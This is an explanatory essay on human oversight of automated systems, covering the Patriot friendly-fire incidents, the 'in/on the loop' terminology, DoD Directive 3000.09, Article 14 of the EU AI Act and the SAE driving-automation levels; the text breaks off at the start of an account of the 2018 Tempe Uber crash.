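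Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are harder to tell apart and many of them are friendly, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement.

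### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Their missile killed both airmen.

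The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit display did not show. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it.

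*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a human had to approve the launch and did. The approval added little protection because the crew had almost nothing to check the computer against. The computer had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the aircraft, so it was not independent evidence, though it may have looked like it. A wider picture of the air traffic would have been new evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

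The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working without a full connection to headquarters, not that the computer was acting alone. A reader searching the report for evidence about autonomous weapons could easily misunderstand the phrase.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. Whether a minute was long enough therefore depended on how likely such a missile was, which the symbol on the screen did not show.

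### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. In Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptors' seekers found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the interceptors and turned, but they followed. Navy officials told White's father that it was probably over within four seconds, according to CBS News'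 *The Patriot Flawed?*.

Under the standby rule, the automatic mode in effect required approval again, because nothing could fire until a person acted. That person was in the loop by the strict definition. But the approval was an order that sounded like preparation, and the officer either did not know or did not remember what it would do. A useful definition of approval should therefore require the person to know what they are approving.

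US Central Command's official summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. It says two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, their reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary may call the "ready" order a launch order because it led to a launch, but the two accounts still disagree about whether anybody decided to fire. Scharre supports Hawley's version, but he relies partly on correspondence with Hawley, so his account isn't fully independent confirmation.

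The accounts of what happened to the officer also differ. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch, but Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and a product of hindsight.

### Training and trust

US Patriots fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against the friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) called the missile defence a substantial success, but found that a "largely automatic" way of operating suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace used by 41,000 friendly flights.

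The mix of traffic affects how often an alarm is correct. If, hypothetically, the software mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would classify 99.98% of friendly flights correctly. But 41,000 friendly flights would produce about eight false alarms, compared with the nine real missiles, so a crew that believed every alarm would be wrong nearly half the time. In a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly flights, the same crew using the same software would nearly always be right.

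The Army had taught its crews to believe the alarms. Hawley's study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), began when the general in charge of air defence training asked how the incidents had come about. It describes a culture of reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". Tests had repeatedly shown that the computer misclassified aircraft, but operator training, which consisted largely of drills, did not cover this. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skills in tracking other air traffic.

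The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", but the US Army's board thought the training standard was too limited for such a lethal weapon. Both can be true, since a crew can meet a standard that doesn't include recognising false alarms.

The general summed up the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had described the same difficulty in industrial plants 20 years earlier, and Hawley had warned the Army about it in 1992, after reviewing the research on automation. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Patriot already had a requirement for "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and Hawley thinks the Army could satisfy it with little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

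Two incidents can't show how much difference better training would have made. Any crew facing the Tornado would have had the same broad criteria, missing codes and lack of an IFF response. A crew with more practice with false alarms might have waited a few seconds longer, which could have been enough, but they would have had to wait while apparently under attack.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. Hawley agreed that soldiers should be the ultimate decision makers, but added that they are not if they accept the computer's recommendation uncritically. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could already have refused to fire, so restoring operator approval everywhere would not by itself have fixed the problem. It could also leave the system unable to do its job. After the second incident, the Air Force required its own specific authorisation for every launch, which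 Hawley thinks often takes too long against a ballistic missile. He still supports automatic operation against a mass attack, where operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems in the system and its training. Hawley was less positive a year later. He wrote that crews now trained on similar incidents and learned how to question the computer's classifications, but that training was not substantially longer and people still left the job before becoming really proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

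### How the phrases came to sort weapons

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", monitoring how aircraft carried out certain decisions, according to Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*. They would keep the authority to override the aircraft. The Air Force replaced this plan in 2014.

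Human Rights Watch's 2012 report used the phrases to classify the weapons themselves by whether a human has to order each attack, can only override it, or has no part in it. The report also counts weapons with very limited supervision as out of the loop, so that category depends on the quality of the supervision as well as the weapon's design.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) matched the three phrases to "semiautonomous", "human-supervised autonomous" and "fully autonomous" operation. Scharre presented the scheme at UN talks on weapons that April. It was meant to clarify the debate, and one of its main points was that supervised weapons were already common. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire under human supervision when an attack left too little time for a person to respond.

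Scharre and Horowitz also distinguished a machine's relationship to its operator from both its complexity and the task it performs. A toaster and a land mine are both simple devices that work with humans out of the loop, but the land mine's task means that its mistakes can kill people. They concluded that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless without specifying the function it performs autonomously.

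### The launch and the guidance

Whether a human is in the loop can depend on which of a weapon's functions is meant. With the American AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991, the pilot finds an aircraft on radar, decides that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a chosen volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates how to hit it. Principles into Practice points out that the pilot is in the loop for the launch and out of the loop for the guidance.

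A person who controls a missile's launch controls its target only if the missile goes where that person intended. It is usually reasonable to consider only the launch, because the pilot has already chosen the target and the missile is just carrying out that choice. Scharre and Horowitz warn against defining autonomous weapons so broadly that the term covers large numbers of existing ones, and a definition based on guidance would include every homing missile. But in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the guidance found the aircraft. Even an officer who had knowingly approved the launch would have approved an attack on a ballistic missile, not on White's plane.

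Some decisions come before the launch. In 2026, a dispute arose over the part that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, played in US strikes on Iran. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model, and The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. The Patriot crew also made the final decision when it shot down the Tornado. Amodei's reported statement covers the launch, but not who or what chose the possible targets or what the person could check.

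### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People often describe this policy as requiring a human in the loop for lethal force.

Unlike a rule that requires a human in the loop, the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It mentions commanders as well as operators, so some of the judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to use a weapon. "Appropriate" can also mean different amounts of involvement for different weapons. A commander who activates a defensive system for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea could be exercising appropriate judgment without approving any individual shot.

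The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes weapons an operator can override, so a Patriot in automatic mode would count. The directive does not ban such weapons, but many need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised systems that defend against sudden or massed attacks, which is largely what the Patriot's automatic mode is for. A semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Homing missiles like the AMRAAM are therefore not classed as autonomous, although they can still hit something the operator did not select.

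The United States does promise a human "in the loop" in one area, nuclear weapons. Principles into Practice quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which makes that commitment for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the commitment covers informing the president as well as launching, it includes some of the earlier steps that a promise about only the final decision would leave out.

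Congress had still not settled the question in April 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argued that a statute should set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal force, because the Pentagon was adopting AI faster than legislators were acting. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that produced the 2023 version of the directive, discusses the policy in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The piece argues that the real risk is less killer drones than generals who trust their dashboards too much. A rule that applied only to weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves would not address that risk.

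### The phrases as legal categories

The case for writing the phrases into law is that they distinguish weapons by what happens if the operator does nothing. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* notes that the phrases let lawmakers treat types of weapon differently. An inspector can also check whether a weapon waits for approval without judging how attentive its operators are.

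The default also affects how much damage a fault can do. Scharre argues that the damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the weapon keeps failing before somebody can correct it. Suppose a faulty battery finds a false target every 30 seconds and its operator takes two minutes to notice. In automatic mode, it could fire about four times before the operator halts it. In semi-automatic mode, the operator can refuse each shot, though one who trusts the system without question would approve all four.

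Scharre's best example of a human who did refuse is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he correctly reported a malfunction. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had no comparable reason to doubt their screen. Petrov also had more time than they did. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) puts it at 30 minutes, but he probably had less, because that is roughly the whole flight time of such a missile.

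In that article, Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that policy makers use "on the loop" to move people further away from the systems they supposedly control. They object that supervisors get bored, that the system may act too fast for them, that remote links add delays, and that nobody can understand every part of a complex system while it is running. Most of these objections concern whether oversight works. Better training, slower operation or simpler machines could address some of them. The objections are strongest against a law that treats the presence of a supervisor as sufficient.

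The categories are also hard to apply to a weapon with a mode switch. A Patriot operator goes from "in the loop" to "on the loop" by changing a setting, so a law that banned one category would have to regulate how crews use the weapon, not just what an army buys. Proving afterwards which mode a battery was in could depend on records that the army controls.

Some of the legal disagreement comes from unclear terms. Cook observes in *Taming Killer Robots* that people who argue about whether autonomous weapons are lawful often mean different things by "autonomous" without saying so. A law could avoid much of this confusion by naming the function it covers and stating what happens if the operator does nothing. For a missile launch, it might require the operator's approval except against attacks that leave no time for it, and require that the operator have a source of information other than the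 computer's classification. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have met the first requirement but probably not the second.

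## The European Union's wording, from "in the loop" to Article 14

In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, defined three phrases for human oversight of AI: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, lists what the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to do, without using any of these phrases.

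### The three phrases of 2019

The experts' guidelines were voluntary. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) supported them and defined the phrases in a footnote:

| Phrase | Core of the definition | Human roles it covers |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | "the human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" | Approval |
| On the loop | "human intervention during the design cycle of the system and monitoring the system's operation" | Monitoring, plus work done before the system runs |
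| In command | "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", and to decide when and how to use it | No single role, but it can include a power to override decisions |

The footnote adds that intervening in every decision cycle is often "neither possible nor desirable".

The experts had defined "in the loop" as the *capability* for human intervention in every cycle, but the Commission's version dropped the word "capability". An official who can veto any refusal within 24 hours is able to intervene in every decision, so that official would be in the loop under the experts' wording. The Commission's wording seems to require a human to actually intervene each time, which only an approval rule guarantees.

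"On the loop" combines two jobs that different people may do months apart. At the benefits office, an engineer might set the rule for counting income in January, and an official might watch the refusal rate in June. The definition also places "intervention" in the design cycle and only "monitoring" in the system's operation. Read literally, it would cover an official who can watch the program but cannot stop it.

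A manager who decides not to use the program for homeless applicants is "in command" even without looking at individual cases. The power to override could mean vetoing a decision before it takes effect or correcting it afterwards. None of the definitions mentions retrospective review, although overseeing a system's wider effects on society would presumably require some.

The European Commission presented the phrases as alternative ways to achieve oversight, and its web page on the guidelines still does. A company could therefore choose the least demanding one. But the 2019 document added that the less oversight humans can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs.

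### What Article 14 lists

Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. A provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer is one that uses it. The deployer's overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

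- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

Monitoring matches this list best. The list doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, but it allows this, since an official who has to sign a refusal can disregard the program's recommendation. "Override" would fit a veto, and "reverse" could describe correcting a decision that has already taken effect.

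An "or" joins those verbs, so an agency that can only reverse refusals a month later might argue that it complies. The argument looks weak, because the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks, and reversing a refusal won't return a flat the claimant has already lost. But the article sets no deadline for intervening and doesn't specify what happens if the overseer does nothing.

A list of abilities is still easier to check than a phrase. An inspector can ask an official why the program refused a claim, and can press the stop button to see whether it works. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to refuse the launch but little understanding of how often the computer misclassified aircraft, so it would probably have failed the first item. (The Act does not cover military systems.)

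Some items in Article 14 are harder to test, since an official can know all about automation bias and still be subject to it. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman capacities, because it expects overseers to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop systems they may not fully understand.

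The Act retains the 2019 definition's idea of human control at the design stage. According to the explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, providers should, where appropriate, build in limits that the system itself cannot override. For example, a benefits program might be unable to issue more than 50 refusals a day.

Article 14 requires human approval in one case, remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of people entering an arena with a list of banned fans. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm one false match in 25. If they look at the same blurred photograph, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to one in five. National or EU law can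 waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses, although a false match may do the most harm in these areas.

### When the duties apply

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's eligibility for public benefits. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

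If the benefits office starts using its program before December 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, or must comply sooner if the program's design changes significantly. A private company's system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old credit-scoring system outside Article 14 indefinitely by avoiding significant design changes, which discourages improvements the system may need.

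Organisations preparing for these dates lack detailed technical standards. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one relevant standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers don't yet have an agreed test of whether people can oversee their systems "effectively".

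### Gates and switches

Article 14 lists abilities without specifying how the overseer relates to the decision. Baum and Laux, writing in March 2026, use the AI Act as background for a classification based on cause and effect. They define the two loop phrases in relation to a particular decision process:

- A person is **in the loop** if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. The person works like a gate.
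- A person is **on the loop** if the process produces a decision whenever nobody outside it steps in, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override the decision or to alter the process. The person works like a switch.

Approval is therefore a gate, even if the official signs without thinking, and a veto is a switch.

These definitions describe a person's role in the whole process, not in a single outcome. If an official vetoes one refusal out of 300, that claimant gets a different result only because of the official, but the official is still on the loop for the process. An investigator therefore can't identify the official's role from a record of interventions alone, and also has to find out what would have happened to the other 299 refusals if the official had been absent.

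Someone on the loop can intervene in the decision itself, or can change the software, the screen an approving official uses, how the office organises its work, or who does the approving. For example, a supervisor on the loop who notices that an official in the loop approves every refusal in four seconds could give the job to someone else.

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of being on the loop:

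| Mode | When the person acts | Example at the benefits office | Can the person change an individual decision before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | While the system runs, or at any time before its output takes effect | An official vetoes a refusal | Yes |
| Asynchronous | At intervals, after decisions have taken effect | An auditor finds the severance error and has the program corrected | No, only later decisions |
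| Anticipatory | Beforehand, by setting limits | A manager forbids the program to refuse anyone who lost a job in the past month | Not individually, but the limits shape every decision |

The distinction between synchronous and anticipatory control separates two jobs that the 2019 definition combined. Watching the system is synchronous, while setting its limits is anticipatory. In the example of the car that asks before changing lanes, a driver exercises synchronous control by overriding the route and anticipatory control by adjusting the emergency braking beforehand.

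Baum and Laux restrict the anticipatory mode to limits that somebody sets while the provider's system is in service, for a particular place of use, and can revise after seeing the results. Without this restriction, the mode could include all engineering, because every design choice limits what a system will do later. They count a choice that nobody can revisit as design. They suggest that anticipatory control may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to react. Its weakness is that people have to foresee the problem or learn about it afterwards. For example, the manager would think of protecting people who had just lost a job only after hearing about a case like the severance payment.

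Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. A judge who reads a computer's risk score can still assess the defendant independently, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display can't assess them independently, because the display supplies part of what the surgeon perceives. People on the loop can lose independence in a similar way. A doctor who has worked for years with an early-warning system in intensive care may learn to detect danger the way the system does, and may miss the same patients as a result. Neither the causal definitions nor a list of legal powers would reveal this loss of independence.

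### Does approving everything count as oversight?

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is "systematically prepared for and is in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene", to reduce the system's risks substantially. On this definition, having to approve every decision doesn't make a person an overseer. They also make the stronger claim that oversight is always a form of being on the loop, so an overseer, as such, is never a necessary link in the decision.

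The weaker claim has good support. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work that Baum co-wrote: understanding the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. A rule that requires approval provides only the power to intervene. The official who clears 300 refusals by five o'clock may not understand the system, and someone who fears a reprimand for falling behind may lack the self-control to act on their own judgement.

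An agency could test this by planting ten refusals with known errors among the 300. The review is a real check if the official catches eight of the ten, but it only delays the letters if the official catches none.

Even attentive people don't always improve a decision. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, and also where the AI alone was better than the human. A combination can fall short of the better partner and still beat the human alone, but the finding means that an approver who overrules an accurate program could make its decisions worse.

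The stronger claim is harder to accept, because Article 14 counts the two-person check on biometric matches as an oversight measure, and no one may act on a match until both people have confirmed it. Baum and Laux could reply that the software finds the match by itself, so the two checkers are on the loop for the match and in the loop only for what the arena does about it. But the program also recommends refusing a benefit by itself, so by the same reasoning the benefits official would be on the loop for the recommendation and in the loop for the decision. Almost every approver would then be on the loop for something, and the claim would exclude hardly anyone.

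Baum and Laux do not set out to explain the Act's own terms, so the biometric rule doesn't refute their classification. For an agency, though, whether the checking works matters more than whether a person approves each case or can stop the system. The reviewers in the earlier cost example, who had to approve each case, caught 60 errors out of 100, which seems a substantial reduction in risk.

The distinction is more useful for deciding who should do which job. An official who approves refusals all day may be slow to conclude that the process is faulty, since this would mean that many of their own approvals were wrong. Baum and Laux accept that one person sometimes has to do both jobs, and suggest two ways to limit the damage. One is to spread oversight across an organisation, so that someone independent checks overall patterns and legal compliance. The other is to show the official where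 their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The benefits office could have a colleague decide every twentieth claim without seeing the program's answer, and then compare the results.

### Purposes, questions and legal forms

Crootof and colleagues classify humans by their purpose. They list nine kinds of role a person might serve in an automated decision:

- **Corrective:** catching errors or bias, or adapting the decision to an unusual situation.
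- **Resilience:** acting as a backup or stopping the system in an emergency.
- **Justificatory:** giving reasons that make the decision more legitimate.
- **Dignitary:** protecting the dignity of the people affected.
- **Accountability:** being someone who can bear liability or blame.
- **Stand-in:** representing human values, or serving as proof that somebody has done something about a problem.
- **Friction:** slowing the process down.
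- **"Warm body":** preserving a human job.
- **Interface:** helping people to deal with the system.

A single approval rule can serve some of these purposes and fail at others. The official who clicks through 300 refusals corrects nothing, but does slow the process and provides someone to blame. The rule has therefore failed if the law was meant to improve accuracy, but succeeded if it was meant to ensure accountability, though in a way that seems unfair to the official. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend the human to play, and use a 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate these systems.

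Chiodo and colleagues sort arrangements by how much the human can change the result. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and stopping the program doesn't count as an output.

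| Type | Real questions to the human | Route-planning example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, but the human can stop the program | The driver accepts or rejects a single route |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | The driver picks one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The driver and the program work out the journey together |

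Chiodo and colleagues thus class a driver who must accept or reject one route as a monitor, whereas Baum and Laux would say that the driver is in the loop, because the car has no route until the driver accepts one. The disagreement suggests that "approval" doesn't specify whether a person can change the output or only block it. The benefits official approves each case either way, but if the official can only block a refusal, the claim stays undecided and the woman still has no money. An official who can replace the refusal with a payment can give her what she is owed.

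The theory is a limited guide to practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of more than a million options, but no driver could use the list. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, partly because a person learns something about what the program is doing from each question. They concede that it also makes responsibility harder to assign. Endsley and Kaber's experiments are another reason for caution, because people and computers did worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone.

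In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein (2026) objects that research tends to treat oversight as one thing. Goldenfein distinguishes three forms by how the law and the employer organise the work, with the human as a final decision-maker, a system operator or a "supply chain input". At the benefits office, the official who signs refusals would be a final decision-maker, and the one watching the dashboard would be a system operator. A supply chain input might be a contractor's employee who checks documents for the program. Goldenfein argues that each form distributes accountability differently, and that organisations use oversight rules to manage efficiency and liability as well as to comply. This helps explain why employers might welcome a human overseer who does little to improve accuracy.

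### What one phrase can cover

Some published definitions of "human in the loop" are very broad. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, from the AI assessment company Resaro, applies the phrase to people who review recommendations before any action, can override a running system, or audit decisions afterwards. *Human In The Loop*, from the engineers' association IEEE, also includes annotators who help to train or evaluate a model. Wilson and colleagues quote an academic definition that requires only human input "at some level", which they call practically meaningless. In military writing, *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) defines a user in the loop as one who can start or stop the automation, and a user on the loop as one who controls only its planning.

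These differences affect how to read survey results. When almost all the practitioners in an interview study agree that a human in the loop is the current default, some may mean that a person approves each output and others that a person does an occasional audit. Counts of laws have the same problem. Crootof and colleagues cite a tally of more than 40 US government policies that require human oversight or involvement, and note that it combines humans in the loop with humans on the loop.

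The looser phrase "human in the loop" has also returned to discussions of Article 14. McClune (2026) uses it for the Act's overseer in the headline *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, two years after the law left it out. Other EU laws have their own vocabulary. Schwemer and Koivisto point out that the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires qualified staff only when a user complains about a decision. A platform can therefore remove a post automatically and involve a person afterwards, which is retrospective review. They suggest that the EU use the same definitions of oversight, intervention and review in all its digital laws.

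The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues argue that this gave companies a reason to say only that a system had a human in the loop.

Suppose a supplier promises the benefits office "a human in the loop", and the office has to comply with Article 14. The supplier could keep that promise, on one definition or another, in any of these ways:

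| What the supplier provides | Article 14 abilities it supports | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| An official must approve each refusal | Disregarding an output | A view of the overall refusal rate, and a way to halt the program |
| An official has 24 hours to veto | Overriding an output | Enough time and evidence to use the veto |
| An auditor checks a monthly sample | Detecting anomalies, reversing outputs | Any way to stop a wrong refusal before it takes effect |
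| An employee forwards the letters without seeing the evidence | Almost none | Understanding, interpretation and the power to intervene |

Even approval, which gives the human the most power over each refusal, may not satisfy the duty to detect anomalies. If the refusal rate triples and ten officials share the queue, each official sees only a longer list of plausible cases. The office would also need someone to watch the totals, with the authority to halt the program.

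## Driving levels and the medical scales modelled on them

Engineers and regulators describe automated driving with six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an engineering association, first published them in 2014, adapting a German scale that lacked the top level. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the current edition, better known by its number, J3016. Researchers have since proposed similar scales for surgical robots, sometimes using the same numbers and names for quite different divisions of work between human and machine.

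### Five questions about driving

J3016 covers the real-time work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It leaves out the choice of where and when to travel. The levels come from five questions about the system:

1. Does it control either the steering or the speed?
2. Does it control both at once?
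3. Does it also watch the road and respond to objects and events?
4. If it fails or meets conditions it can't handle, does it bring the car to a safe stop by itself?
5. Does it work only under certain conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather?

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
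| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4. High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full driving automation | System | System | System | Any that a typical driver could manage |

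A level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. A commuter might drive to the motorway at level 0, use a level 1 feature to keep distance from the vehicle ahead, switch on a level 3 feature in a traffic jam, and get out at the office while a level 4 feature parks the car. The Defense Science Board had complained that people read the ten-level scale as if a vehicle operated at only one level, and J3016 explicitly rules out reading its own levels that way.

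Emergency braking doesn't count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Ordinary cruise control doesn't count either, because it doesn't respond to other traffic.

SAE International also warns against treating the numbers as a ranking. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. The level does not reflect the conditions a feature can handle, except at level 5, which removes the limits on them. SAE International acknowledges that it combined two independent axes into one for simplicity, and that an accurate description needs both the level and the conditions. People who hear only "level 4" will probably still assume that it is more advanced than level 3, especially as the names run from "partial"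 to "full".

### Who has to notice

Suppose two cars have the same cameras, computer and software for driving in motorway traffic. One manufacturer calls the feature level 2 and the other calls it level 3. Both steer and brake by themselves, and normally a passenger couldn't tell them apart. Then a mattress falls off a lorry ahead, and neither car recognises it.

The driver of the level 2 car was supposed to watch for things like the mattress, whereas in the level 3 car the system was supposed to do it, and the person in the driver's seat could have been looking elsewhere without neglecting any duty under J3016. The manufacturer of the level 3 car has promised more, though its car may not be better. Manufacturers assign a feature's level based on what they designed the feature to do, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests can conclusively establish that level.

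The person's job changes again at level 4:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's job | Watch the road and the system constantly | Respond to requests and to obvious faults, such as a burst tyre | None |
| Warning before they must act | None guaranteed | Normally at least several seconds | They never have to act |
| If they do nothing | The car may hit something it didn't recognise | The system eventually disengages, and the car may stop in its lane if it has a separate function for that | The system brings the car to a safe stop |

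The level 2 driver has the monitoring role, since the car continues unless they step in. The level 3 user is on call, which is not one of the four roles in the benefits example. J3016 describes this user as "receptive" and compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching the alarm.

Responding to the alarm is harder than hearing it, because the user has five seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. At 60 mph, the car covers 440 feet in that time. Bainbridge's plant operators had far longer to get a feel for the process before taking over. A manufacturer can give more than the minimum notice when the car is approaching the end of a motorway, but not when a sensor fails.

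Level 2 gives the driver more continuous work, but of a kind that people do badly. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, call this "leftover allocation", a practice Bainbridge had described in which people are left with whatever designers can't automate. They compare the driver to someone whose only teammate has all the instructions and may stop working without notice. That person must then finish the job and take all the blame if it goes wrong.

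Canellas and Haga give the example of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier. Tesla responded that the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. That is consistent with level 2, which requires the driver to pay attention. Canellas and Haga reply that research going back to the 1950s had shown that people can't monitor for long periods, so such crashes were foreseeable and the designers share responsibility. They also report that Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 scale, considers the driving levels unsuited to their context.

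The argument about foreseeability is strong and matters for legal liability. But it doesn't show that level 2 makes driving more dangerous overall, because Canellas and Haga discuss a handful of fatal crashes and don't compare crash rates with and without the feature.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a place with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

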